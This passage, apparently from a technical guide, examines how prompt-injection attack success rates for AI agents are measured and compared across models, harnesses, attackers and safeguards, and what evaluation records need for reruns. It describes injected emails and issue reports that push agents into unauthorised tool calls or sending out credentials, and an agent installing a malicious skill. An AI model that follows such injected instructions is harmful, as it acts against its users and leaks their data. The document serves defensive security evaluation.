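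The shared name is a separate problem, because someone who looks up the score for "Claude Mythos Preview" could find either 30% or 60%.

### Old attacks on later models

One way to isolate the model is to keep the attacks fixed. After their email contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed the collected attacks on models that the participants had not targeted:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
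| GPT-4o | 58% |
| GPT-5 mini | 47% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 32% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 22% (22.8% before rounding down) |

The order suggests that newer models and special training help, but the test setup also differed between models. The researchers passed the emails to the two GPT-5 models as tool messages because those models are trained to give such content less authority than the user's instructions. They call their model comparisons descriptive rather than causal, because outsiders cannot separate the effects of architecture, training data, safety procedures and inference settings in a closed model.

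The set-up can also change the score a lot, even when the model stays the same. When the researchers ran the same attacks on GPT-4o in a simple coding agent, with a different system prompt, context and tools, the success rate fell from 58% to 37%. That 21-point drop is almost twice the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini.

The replay rates are also not comparable with the contest results. A replayed attack counted as a success if it triggered the unauthorised tool call. In the contest, the email also had to reach the assistant and get past any detector, and fewer than 1% of submissions met all three conditions.

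SecAlign's attack success rate was 32% in the contest but under 5% on AgentDojo, probably mainly because the attacks were different. AgentDojo combines a few fixed templates with many tasks, whereas the contest's participants wrote their own emails, knew which defences they faced and often imitated ordinary work requests. A model trained to ignore obvious injected commands may still act on a friendly reminder that appears to come from a colleague. Other models' rates were also lower on benchmarks than in the contest. GPT-4o's was 20% on AgentDojo, and GPT-5's was at most 0.2% on the agent benchmarks in an earlier study. SecAlign's contest result is therefore better evidence that the older benchmarks are easy than that its training failed.

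As with any fixed attack set, the replay may flatter newer models, because nobody has adapted the attacks to them.

### A competition across 13 models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports a competition in which 464 participants attacked many models over the same period. In 18 of the 41 scenarios the agent used tools such as email or shopping services, in 15 it wrote code, and in eight it operated a computer through screenshots. Each scenario began partway through a conversation, with one marked place for the attacker's text. The attacker could read the conversation and knew which harmful action to cause. To succeed, the attack had to make the agent take that action within one turn and, in most scenarios, also hide the attack from the user in its final message.

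The organisers gave the models random names so that reputation would not influence which ones people attacked, and asked for the providers' filters to be switched off. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This 17-fold spread is strong evidence that the choice of model matters, but smaller gaps are harder to interpret because participants divided their effort unevenly and test conditions differed between models. Most models ran with thinking (reasoning before answering) switched off, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 ran with it on. Three models could not read images and so skipped the computer-use scenarios, where Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, with a rate of 16.2%. Without those scenarios, it would still have ranked last, but by a much smaller margin.

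The organisers later replayed 2,679 successful attacks, including on a model that had not taken part. The attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Some of that gap is due to selection, because the set includes attacks chosen because they had worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers took at most nine attacks per model and scenario, so at most 369 were chosen that way. Even if all 369 worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro again, about 36% of the other attacks must also have worked on it. At most 19% of those other attacks can have worked on Gemini 3 Pro, so selection cannot explain the whole improvement.

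### One model family across its system cards

Developers publish a system card, a report on safety and capability tests, with each major model. The table covers Claude Opus 4.5 through Opus 5, using Anthropic's 2025 card for Opus 4.5 and its 2026 cards for Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The Opus 4.7 figures come from the Opus 4.8 card. All results are without added safeguards and with thinking on, except for the 8.0%, which comes from an Anthropic chart that does not separate results with thinking on from those with thinking off.

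| Model | Coding: scenarios broken within 200 attempts | Computer use: scenarios broken within 200 attempts | Browser: share of attempts that succeeded | What else changed since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 10.0% | 0% | 8.0% | Start of the series |
| Opus 4.6 | 0% | 78.6% | 0.3% | Computer use: stronger attacker. Browser: new environments, 10 attempts instead of 100, code grader instead of a model |
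| Opus 4.7 | 60.0% | 7.1% | 40.0% | Coding: newly trained attacker. Computer use: possibly a different attacker. Browser: new environments and attacks |
| Opus 4.8 | 57.5% | 50.0% | 31.5% | Nothing in the tests |
| Opus 5 | 32.5% | 7.1% | 3.7% | Browser: possibly a different harness |

Opus appears far less secure in the coding column from version 4.6 to 4.7 because the attacker changed. The tests use Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. The standard version could no longer find attacks that worked on the latest models, so Gray Swan trained a stronger one, and Anthropic warns readers not to compare the new results with earlier cards. The Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 cards have no model in common on the coding test, so their figures can't be used to link the old attacker's scores to the new one's.

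When Anthropic switched to a stronger attacker for computer use, it also ran that attacker on Opus 4.5, which links the old scores to the new ones. Opus 4.5's attack success rate rose from 0% to 78.6%, the same rate as Opus 4.6, so the jump in the table comes from the stronger attacker rather than the new model.

Neighbouring rows are more informative when the test stayed the same, as it did between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On computer use, Opus 4.8 was clearly less secure, with the attack success rate per attempt rising from 0.46% to 7.14%. The browser result fell from 40.0% to 31.5%, but professional testers had developed those attacks against Opus 4.7, which gives Opus 4.8 an advantage. In the coding test, which model looks more secure depends on the measure. Opus 4.8 had one fewer broken scenario out of 40, but its attack success rate per attempt was three times as high (7.03% against 2.34%).

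Whether a new model appears more or less robust than its predecessor can also depend on whether thinking is enabled. On Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which tests tool use, attackers succeeded within 100 attempts 16.5% of the time against Opus 4.5, compared with 14.8% against Opus 4.6 without thinking and 21.7% with it. Anthropic was still investigating why, but its lack of access to the scenarios and the model's responses limited what it could find out. Anthropic and Gray Swan had also corrected grading faults in the benchmark, so these numbers may not match those in earlier system cards.

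By the time of Opus 5, Anthropic had replaced the benchmark with one based on newer competition attacks, because its models were scoring close to the maximum on the old one. On the new benchmark, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Those two rates are comparable, but the 5.5% can't be compared with the 9.6% that Opus 4.8 scored within 100 attempts on the old benchmark.

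A less obvious problem with the last row of the table is that its browser results may come from different harnesses. The coding and browser figures for Opus 4.8 without safeguards exactly match those in its own card. New runs would rarely do that, so Anthropic probably reused the old results. Reuse is reasonable if nothing else has changed, but the Opus 5 card specifies that the browser agent ran in the company's Claude Cowork product, which the earlier card mentions only as one of the products the test is meant to represent. If the earlier runs used another harness, that could explain part of the fall from 31.5% to 3.7%.

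The safeguards also changed between these cards. With safeguards on, the browser rate for Opus 4.8 with thinking was 0.5% in its own card and 0.08% in the next card, after Anthropic moved the test to a stronger set of safeguards called auto mode. A customer who saw only these figures might credit the model with an improvement that came from the safeguards.

### Bridging runs

A bridging run is an extra run that changes only one component, so that evaluators can link an old score to a new one. Suppose that a team replaces both the model and the harness of its agent, and the attack success rate falls from 24% to 6%. Two bridging runs complete the table (all four figures are invented):

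| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 24% | 20% |
| New model | 14% | 6% |

The effects are then simple subtractions:

- New model in the old harness: 14 − 24 = −10 points
- New model in the new harness: 6 − 20 = −14 points
- New harness with the old model: 20 − 24 = −4 points
- New harness with the new model: 6 − 14 = −8 points

The interaction is how much the effect of one change differs once the other has been made. Subtracting the two model effects gives −14 − (−10) = −4 points, and subtracting the two harness effects gives the same answer. Of the total fall of 18 points, 10 come from changing the model alone, 4 from changing the harness alone, and 4 appear only when both are changed. One possible cause is that the new harness marks outside text in a way that only the new model has learned to handle.

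The model change accounts for 10 points if the team makes it first and 14 if the team changes the harness first, so its effect has no single value. Averaging the two orders gives 12 points for the model and 6 for the harness, which is a fair summary as long as the team also publishes the four scores. Whether an interaction appears can also depend on whether the team compares differences or ratios. Here it appears in both, because multiplying the two separate reductions would predict a combined rate of 11.7% rather than the actual 6%.

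Interactions are hard to measure because they combine the chance errors of four scores. With 500 independent attacks in each cell, the 95% interval for the total change would be about −22 to −14 points, but the interval for the interaction would be about −10 to 2. Detecting a 4-point interaction reliably would take around 2,500 attacks per cell, compared with about 240 for the 10-point model effect. Using the same attacks in all four cells would usually reduce the number of attacks needed.

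Real grids of this kind exist. Anthropic tested browser agents with different models and safeguards:

| | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Opus 4.5 | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Moving from Sonnet 4.5 with the old safeguards to Opus 4.5 with the improved ones would lower the rate by 9.4 points. Changing only the model would lower it by 3.2 points, and changing only the safeguards would lower it by 8.9. These separate reductions add up to 12.1 points, which is 2.7 more than the combined reduction, so the interaction is positive, at 2.7 points. The improved safeguards probably block many of the attacks that Opus 4.5 would have resisted anyway.

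A bridging run can reverse a conclusion. Between the two phases of the email contest, the organisers updated a classifier that screened messages for injections. Abdelnabi and colleagues later ran both versions on the attacks from both phases that had triggered the tool. The new version caught more attacks in each set: 67.8% against 60.4% in the first phase, and 48.7% against 42.5% in the second. Comparing only the old version's first-phase score (60.4%) with the new version's second-phase score (48.7%) would make the update look harmful, because the second-phase attacks were harder to catch.

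Scores near 0% or 100% can hide an effect. Anthropic's computer-use results for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 without thinking form another grid:

| | Original attacker, 1 attempt | Original attacker, 200 attempts | Stronger attacker, 1 attempt | Stronger attacker, 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.71% | 28.6% | 35.4% | 85.7% |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.29% | 7.1% | 20.0% | 85.7% |

Within 200 attempts, the new model looks better only against the original attacker, because the stronger attacker succeeds in almost every scenario against both models. With a single attempt, the improvement is 15.4 points against the stronger attacker and less than half a point against the original, which rarely succeeds. Evaluators who bridge two attackers should therefore publish results for more than one attack budget. The 200-attempt figures are also coarse because they cover only 14 scenarios. The fall from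 28.6% to 7.1% is a difference of three scenarios and could be chance.

### If the old model is gone

Once the old model is retired, one cell of the grid can usually no longer be filled. In the invented example, the team could not run the old model in the new harness, so it would never obtain the 20%. It could still run the new model in the old harness and get 14%. That splits the fall of 18 points into 10 from changing the model and 8 from then changing the harness, but the team could not measure the interaction between the two changes.

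If the team estimated the missing score by assuming that the effects add up, it would get 24 + 6 − 14 = 16%, four points below the true figure. Running an open-weight reference model in both harnesses would give some evidence about the harness, but it can't replace the old model.

If the old harness has also stopped working, the team has only the two original scores. It can re-grade the saved transcripts under one rule, which removes any difference between graders, and replay the old attacks on the new agent. It can report that the complete system's rate fell from 24% to 6%, but not how much of the fall was due to the model. The easiest solution is to run the missing combination during the provider's notice period, before anyone needs the result.

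### When the benchmark changes and the model does not

METR reported a time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 of 4 hours 49 minutes on its original task suite and 5 hours 20 minutes on the revised suite of January 2026. The model was the same, so the increase of 31 minutes, or about 11%, comes from the revised measurement.

Comparing an older model's score on the original suite with Opus 4.5's score on the revised one would make the improvement look 11% larger than comparing both models on the original suite. Multiplying every old score by 1.11 would not solve the problem, because that factor comes from one model and the new tasks may be easier for some models than for others. The safer method is to run several models on both versions and compare models only within the same version.

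Scores on security benchmarks can change by much more than this. Opus 4.5's score, for example, rose from 0% to 78.6% under a stronger attacker. Every score should have a version number beside it, and a chart that spans two versions should have a break in the line.

### Rerun, start again or withdraw

The right response depends on what changed and whether the old components still exist.

| Situation | Response |
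|---|---|
| Only the model changed, and the old one is still available | Rerun both models side by side on the same attacks |
| The model and another component changed together | Run the missing combinations, starting with any that need a model due for retirement |
| The grader changed or had a fault | Re-grade the saved runs on both sides of the comparison |
| Nearly all attacks fail, or nearly all succeed | Start a new series with harder or easier attacks, and run several models in both series |
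| The tasks, attacker or attack budget changed | Start a new series, and carry over only the models that evaluators have run again |
| An important component of one score is unknown or lost | Withdraw the comparison, unless a bridging run can show that the component makes little difference |

If the planned comparison is too expensive, the best single bridging run is often the new model in the old set-up, because it doesn't require running the retired model again. Models used to link two series should have middling scores in both. A model that scores 0% on the old test, as Opus 4.5 did with thinking on, shows that the new test is harder but is little help in converting other scores.

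Evaluators should not withdraw a comparison just because it is inconclusive. The two Mythos Preview results are still useful as counts of 3 and 6 in ten, and more runs could settle whether the later checkpoint was better. Withdrawing a comparison is appropriate when more runs of the new system would not help, for instance because nobody knows whether the old score included a provider's classifier, or because the old attacks never reached the agent. In the classifier case, both scores may still accurately describe what each team ran, and evaluators need to withdraw only the claim that one system is more secure. If the attacks never reached the agent, the old score also needs a correction.

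## Judging whether a published record is enough for a rerun

Rerunning an old test, or comparing its score with a new one, depends on what the original team wrote down and saved. No standard defines how much is enough for a security test of an agent, though several documents cover part of the question.

### What current guidance asks for

The most relevant official text in the United States is NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, which CAISI released as a draft in January 2026. It covers both language models and agent systems, from choosing a benchmark to reporting results. CAISI calls the practices preliminary and voluntary. According to DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), the draft calls for evaluators to document settings such as reasoning effort and temperature, and gives a budget of 500,000 weighted tokens as an example of an agent limit. The draft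 focuses on capability. According to a line from its introduction quoted in Princeton University's comment, many of the practices also apply to other properties, such as robustness. Evaluators who test resistance to attack therefore have to work out for themselves which practices apply.

The comment period ended on March 31, 2026, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November 2026, CAISSI released a separate draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, and uplift is the help a system gives people beyond what they could already do. The new draft covers a different kind of evaluation, so it does not replace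 AI 800-2.

The July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on AI 800-2 and lists what to keep. Evaluators should save the full logs of the tested model and any model judge, along with the model version, provider, code commit and all protocol settings. They should label each log as a debugging, development or final run, and keep a list of the settings they tried and discarded. Without that list, a reader can't tell whether the team tried one configuration or chose the highest-scoring of thirty. Under the guidance, evaluators should also record whether the model's safeguards were on, and why.

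However, the network's more detailed guidance excludes both agent evaluations and red-team testing, and most agent security tests are one or the other. The network notes that many of the practices apply to agents anyway, but it refers readers back to AI 800-2, which is an unfinished draft, and to several research papers for harness design and sandbox configuration. A team could follow the network's list and still publish nothing about its container image, network rules or attack budget.

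The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to a legal requirement for reproducibility. The network's guidance notes that an appendix to the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers who sign can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which binds them either way. The chapter is for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, so it does not bind a university group or a security company that tests agents. A developer might also satisfy a regulator that its results are reproducible without publishing enough for outsiders to repeat the test.

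Researchers have also proposed evaluation cards, which are standard summaries published alongside a result. Cards make gaps easy to see, but they are voluntary and can't supply details that nobody recorded. Teams that publish an agent security score don't currently have to release a usable record.

### An audit of twelve benchmark papers

In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) measured how much benchmark papers disclose. They began the work after finding two SWE-bench Verified scores, about ten points apart, for nominally the same model. They spent an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's repository and still couldn't decide which score to cite. The two teams had used different harnesses, and the version tag on the official harness had changed in the meantime.

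Their scoring scheme has five fields:

| Field | What full marks require |
|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version or commit, exact subset of tasks, grader version |
| Harness specification | Harness version, system prompt, tools, stopping rule, container digest |
| Inference settings | Model, inference engine, sampling settings, seed, run date, how repeated attempts combine into a score |
| Cost | Tokens, tool calls, elapsed time, price |
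| Failure breakdown | A count for each type of failure, linked to tasks |

Each field scores 0 if the information is absent, 0.5 if it is partial and 1 if it is complete. A paper's score is the unweighted average of the fields that apply to it. Eight agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and four static tests (HumanEval, MBPP, GSM8K and MMLU) averaged 0.66. None of the eight agent papers included a container digest, though several named an image by its tag, and none included cost figures. Only two of the twelve papers scored 1 for inference settings.

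The paper that introduced SWE-bench shows how the scoring works. It scored 0.5 for benchmark identity because it gives the number of tasks (2,294) and a clear rule for success, but no version for the dataset or grader. It also scored 0.5 for inference settings because it states that the models always output the most likely token and made one attempt per task, but omits the run date and the inference engine. It scored 0 for the harness because it includes a prompt template but lists no tools, no environment image and no stopping rule beyond producing a patch. It also scored 0 for cost, so its average could not exceed 0.4 even with full marks for the failure breakdown.

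Moghadasi and Ghaderi acknowledge that another auditor might have marked the harness field "not applicable", because the paper tests models directly instead of putting them in an agent. That one judgement would raise the highest possible score by a quarter, from 0.4 to 0.5, because the same points would be divided by four instead of five.

The averages are rough for other reasons too. A single auditor read each paper once. The web versions of two papers, OSWorld and MLE-bench, failed to load, so the auditor relied on their abstracts and repositories and may have missed details in the full text. The gap between agent and static benchmarks may also come partly from the scheme, since a static test has little or no harness to describe and inapplicable fields are left out of the average. The missing digests and cost figures are stronger evidence, because all eight agent papers lacked both.

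When a report omits costs, readers may not be able to tell that the team ran only part of a benchmark. A full run of a large agent benchmark can cost thousands of dollars per model, so teams sometimes run only a subset. This is reasonable if the report identifies the subset, but Moghadasi and Ghaderi found that some papers present a partial run as complete.

These benchmarks test general abilities such as coding and desktop use. For security tests, the scheme would also need fields for the attack budget, the system the attackers tuned their attacks on, and the provider's filters. A prompt-injection paper could omit all three and still score 1.0, even though nobody could repeat its result. Averaging the fields is also a poor way to decide whether a rerun is possible, because reporting costs thoroughly doesn't make up for failing to identify the model.

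Security papers are unlikely to do much better. Most of the ones Evertz and colleagues reviewed left the driving model unclear. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, a review from September 2026, covers 22 agent-security studies. All of them had public artefacts, so they probably give a favourable picture of the field, but even their files may be incomplete or fail to run.

### The Hermes record, row by row

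A record can have an entry under every heading and still leave most of the configuration unknown. *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is an example. Its four authors, who work for China Mobile, submitted it in July 2026 as an Internet-Draft, a document proposed to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). It is an individual proposal, and this first version, numbered 00, expires on January 6, 2027. The IETF asks readers to cite such drafts only as work in progress, and a later version may correct the problems described here.

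The draft proposes 55 metrics in four groups: model-native, interaction, operational and basic security. Each metric is the percentage of test cases that the agent passes, and a weighted average of the groups gives a score out of 100. An agent that scores below 60 is high-risk, and its operator must take it offline. Han and colleagues warn that a score can mislead people who don't know what the evaluators tested and under what conditions, and they recommend publishing those details with the score.

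They apply the framework to two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. Hermes has the fuller record of the two, and this is the set-up they give for it:

| Row | Entry | What a second team would have to guess |
|---|---|---|
| System under test | Hermes AI Agent Gateway | Version, system prompt, tools, permissions |
| Driving model | "DeepSeek-Llama-70B (updated), Jiutian JT-35B" | Exact files, quantisation, settings, which model produced which result |
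| Access method | OpenAI-compatible interface, through the Huanxin proxy on port 8642 | Who served the models, what the proxy changes or stores |
| Deployment | Server-side, fully automated evaluation | How the servers were arranged, how the automation works |
| Hardware | Windows 10 Pro, Intel Core i7-12700, 64 GB of memory, API latency under 5 milliseconds | Where the models ran |
| Software | Python 3.11, FastAPI 0.110+, uvicorn 0.29+, SQLite 3.x, Nginx 1.30.0, huanxin_proxy | Most of the installed versions |
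| Detection engines | garak 0.14.2 and five others | Source, version and rules of the other five |

These well-chosen headings cover the model, the access path, the hardware, the software and the grader, which is more than many papers attempt, but the entries under them have problems.

"DeepSeek-Llama-70B" may refer to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, an open-weight model that DeepSeek published, but the draft gives no repository or commit to confirm it. The draft also gives no date for "updated", which could mean a newer release, further training or a fresh download. The second model belongs to China Mobile's own Jiutian family. Two models drove the Hermes agent, but it has only one score, 57.3. Han and colleagues do not explain whether they averaged the two models' results, took the worse one or used different models for different metrics. A reader therefore cannot tell whether, for example,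 one model scored 40 and the other 75.

"OpenAI-compatible" describes the format of the requests but doesn't identify the service that answered them. The port number would help someone connect to the original network, but a second team would need to know whether the proxy filters requests, adds instructions or reuses stored answers.

The models probably ran on a computer that the table omits, rather than the one in the hardware row. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up about 140 GB, more than twice the memory listed. A 4-bit copy would take up about 35 GB and could fit, but it would run slowly on a desktop processor. A latency under 5 milliseconds must refer to the network connection or the gateway, because a model of this size needs far longer to write an answer. Response time also affects the score, because the draft counts a test case as failed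 if the agent doesn't respond in time, but the case study gives no time limit.

The plus sign in "FastAPI 0.110+" suggests that the team copied an installation requirement instead of checking which version was running. Anyone who followed that requirement in 2027 could install a much later release. "SQLite 3.x" covers more than twenty years of releases. The record gives an exact version for Nginx, a web server, but none for the proxy, which is more likely to affect the result.

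The graders have a similar problem. Garak is a public tool that scans language models for weaknesses, so a second team could get the same version and run many of the same probes. The other five engines, such as `memory_guard_engine` and `compliance_engine`, have no version or public source listed. Han and colleagues do not say which engine graded which metric, but judging by the engines' names, these five seem to have graded many of the operational and basic security tests. Hermes scored 96.67 and 91.67 in those groups, so its best results may depend on the graders that outsiders know least about.

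The record also omits the run dates, the number of test cases and the number of repeats. All 54 metric results in the two case studies are 0, 66.7 or 100. A score of 66.7 would fit two passes in three cases. If every metric had only three cases, the 95% interval would run from 0 to 56 for a score of 0, and from 21 to 94 for 66.7. The evaluators may instead have given each metric one of three grades (fail, partial pass or pass) and converted the grades to numbers. That would explain why Hermes scored exactly 0 on a batch of jailbreak prompts. Under the draft's own formula, a 0 would mean that every prompt succeeded. Readers need the case counts to know which scoring method the evaluators used.

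### The thinner OpenClaw record

The OpenClaw record omits the hardware, operating system, supporting software and grader. Unlike the Hermes record, it includes the agent's version, 2026.2.9. It also lists the two models that drove the agent, a commercial "Qwen-3.5 full-capacity model" and a copy of Qwen3-32b served locally through Ollama, but without a snapshot for the first or a quantisation level for the second.

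However, it describes the agent's behaviour in more detail. In one test, the user asked for a paper but supplied a link that did not match it. The agent noticed the error and stopped when it used the commercial model, but with the local model it downloaded the file and saved a false summary. Han and colleagues scored this metric 0, even though the agent passed with the commercial model.

These descriptions make some of the findings usable even if the scores aren't. For example, Han and colleagues report that OpenClaw installed a malicious third-party skill without checking its source, scanning its code or confining it to a sandbox. Another team could install version 2026.2.9, write a harmless skill that imitates the attack and see whether anything blocks it. This would retest the finding without rebuilding the original test, and it would need only a few details that the record lacks, such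 as OpenClaw's security settings.

### Recomputing the two scores

Because Han and colleagues published the result for each metric, readers can check their arithmetic. Within each group, all the metrics have equal weight.

| Group | OpenClaw: metrics and weight | OpenClaw: score | Hermes: metrics and weight | Hermes: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-native | 2, 23% | 25 | 7, 23% | 28.57 |
| Interaction | 5, 27% | 26.68 | 9, 25% | 7.41 |
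| Operational | 2, 23% | 0 | 10, 25% | 96.67 |
| Basic | 7, 27% | 9.53 | 12, 27% | 91.67 |
| Overall | 16 | 15.53 | 38 | 57.3 |

OpenClaw's model-native score is wrong. Both metrics in that group have a result of 0, so their average is 0, not 25. The overall score should be

0 × 0.23 + 26.68 × 0.27 + 0 × 0.23 + 9.53 × 0.27 = 9.78

or more than a third lower than the published 15.53. One possible explanation is that an earlier version of the table gave half marks on one metric because one of the two models had passed, since 50 and 0 average 25. OpenClaw is high-risk with either score, so the error does not change the verdict.

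The Hermes sums are correct, but two metrics are in the wrong groups. The Hermes tables count input-output traceability under basic security, while the framework puts it under interaction security. They also count security policy consistency under operational security, while the framework puts it under basic security. Moving both metrics to the framework's groups raises the Hermes score from 57.3 to 59.6, less than half a point below the medium-risk band.

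The weights also differ between the agents. Applying OpenClaw's weights to the published Hermes group scores gives 55.6. The framework lets evaluators adjust the weights to suit the type of agent, which makes sense for a company assessing one product. But Han and colleagues also intend the scores to support comparisons between agents, which requires using the same weights for each agent.

Even with equal weights, the overall scores would not be comparable, because only 12 metrics appear in both case studies, and some of those involve different tests. For "hallucination mitigation", the evaluators gave OpenClaw tasks with false premises or mismatched content, but gave Hermes malicious instructions disguised in Base64 or hexadecimal code. On the five shared interaction metrics, OpenClaw averages 26.68 and Hermes 0, although Hermes's overall score is almost six times OpenClaw's corrected one.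 The two scores therefore can't be used to choose between the agents. Han and colleagues do not rank them either, and their written analysis is mainly about the weaknesses each agent showed.

### A completed record

A practical way to judge a record is to write down the commands that would start the run and mark every point that requires a guess. For Hermes, the first such point is the model download.

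The record below should need very few. It describes a test of an agent that sorts issue reports in a code repository. Some reports contain hidden instructions to send a test credential to an outside address. The test, model, harness and values are all fictional, and a real record would include the full hashes and links to the files.

An entry is marked "essential" if another team would have to guess at part of the set-up without it. It is marked "comparison" if the team could run the test without it but would have trouble deciding whether the old and new scores agree, and "diagnosis" if it helps explain a disagreement.

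| Field | Entry | Needed for |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and boundary | How often a report makes the agent send out the credential; includes model, harness and provider's filters, excludes the company's firewall | Essential |
| Driving model | `delta-3-2026-08-20`; same name returned on every call | Essential |
| Model settings | Temperature 0.7; high reasoning effort; 8,000 output tokens per call; no seed | Essential |
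| Access path | Developer's API, version 2026-09-01; client library 4.2.1; no proxy or router | Essential |
| Safeguards | Provider's injection classifier on; fallback models off | Essential |
| Harness | TriageBot, commit hash; saved copy of every request, with system prompt and 11 tool definitions | Essential |
| Permissions and memory | Shell commands approved automatically; no plugins; memory empty at start | Essential |
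| Limits and retries | 60 turns and 30 minutes per run; 120 seconds per command; two retries after an API error | Essential |
| Software | Container digest for x86-64; saved image; lock file | Essential |
| Resources | Four cores, 8 GiB guaranteed and 16 GiB kill limit per run; ten runs at a time | Essential |
| Network and clock | Mock server receives all outside traffic; clock runs normally | Essential |
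| Attacks | 100 injections, set 1.2, file hash; four attempts with each, no changes between attempts | Essential |
| Grader | Script, commit hash; success if the credential reaches the mock server | Essential |
| Run dates | November 3, 08:00, to November 4, 2026, 02:30 UTC | Comparison |
| Tuning target | Attack writers tested their drafts on Delta 2 in the same harness | Comparison |
| Outcomes | 36 successful attacks, 340 failed attacks, 10 timeouts, 8 crashes, 6 classifier blocks | Comparison |
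| Attack success rate | 9.0% of all 400 attempts; 95% interval from 5% to 14%, with attempts at the same task kept together | Comparison |
| Results by task | File with all 400 outcomes | Comparison |
| Ordinary work | Agent sorted 88 of 100 clean reports correctly | Comparison |
| Reference model | Open-weight model run from saved files; 122 of 400 attacks succeeded | Comparison |
| Transcripts and final state | All 400 runs, with credentials removed | Diagnosis |
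| Usage | 240 million input tokens, 4 million output tokens, $280 | Diagnosis |
| Service log | Request IDs, response times, errors | Diagnosis |
| Machine | Processor model, host kernel, container software version | Diagnosis |
| Checks before the run | A sample injection reached the model; outside addresses were unreachable | Diagnosis |
| Known faults | One task's container crashed on all four attempts | Diagnosis |

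The labels assume that another team wants to rebuild this particular test. For a re-grade, the transcripts and final state would be essential and the processor irrelevant. In a test of kernel exploits, the host kernel would be essential. In a capability test, token usage would be needed for comparison. Moghadasi and Ghaderi point out that two methods can reach the same accuracy with token counts that differ a thousandfold.

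Readers can use the outcome counts to recalculate the rate under another rule. The rate is 9.6% if they exclude the 24 timeouts, crashes and blocks, or 15% if they count all of them as successful attacks. The known fault caused four of the eight crashes, so a second team that repairs the container should expect fewer crashes.

A rerun may still be possible when an essential entry is missing. The second team can ask the original evaluators, or run the test with each plausible value and see whether the result changes. Suppose the record above did not state whether shell commands needed approval. If the rate was 8% with approval and 10% without, the omission would matter little. If it was 1% with approval and 40% without, the original 9% would be impossible to interpret until someone found out which setting applied. Testing every combination is practical only when few entries are missing, because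 five unknown settings with two plausible values each would require 32 configurations. The Hermes record is missing more than five entries, and some, such as the rules of the unpublished graders, have no short list of plausible values.

### Cost and value

Software can fill in most of the table. The harness can log its own commit and limits, the provider returns a model name with each response, and the container system can report the digest. People have to write the claim and boundary, find out how the attackers tuned their attacks, and describe known faults. The reference model entry takes the most resources because it requires a second full set of runs.

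Suppose the manual entries take two hours per evaluation, and a team without them would spend 40 hours working out why its score differs. Making the entries then saves as much time as it takes if it prevents one such investigation in every 20 evaluations. These numbers are only illustrative, and the benefit may be larger because a team can't recover some missing details once the provider has retired the model.

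The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science leaves open which items evaluators should prioritise when time or money is short. A sensible rule is to start with the essential items that will disappear soonest. The evaluator has to save the provider's responses during the run, and the container image and any online tool definitions before someone changes or deletes them. Processor details can wait, since anyone who knows the model number can look them up later.

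A developer who is testing a small change to a prompt and will discard the result that afternoon needs only the harness commit, the model name and the logs. A published score, or one that informs a purchase, needs a much fuller record. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) argues that evaluation results increasingly inform certification, regulatory compliance and insurance. An insurer is unlikely to rerun the test itself, so it needs a record that an independent specialist could check.

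Han and colleagues also advise caution about publishing everything, because complete data could reveal a system's memory capacity, concurrency limits and tool thresholds, which an attacker could use to overload it. This is a good reason to withhold the limits of a production system, but a weaker reason to withhold those of a separate test container, which reveal little about the real service. If the test has to use production limits, evaluators can publish the rest of the record and give the sensitive entries to an independent reviewer.
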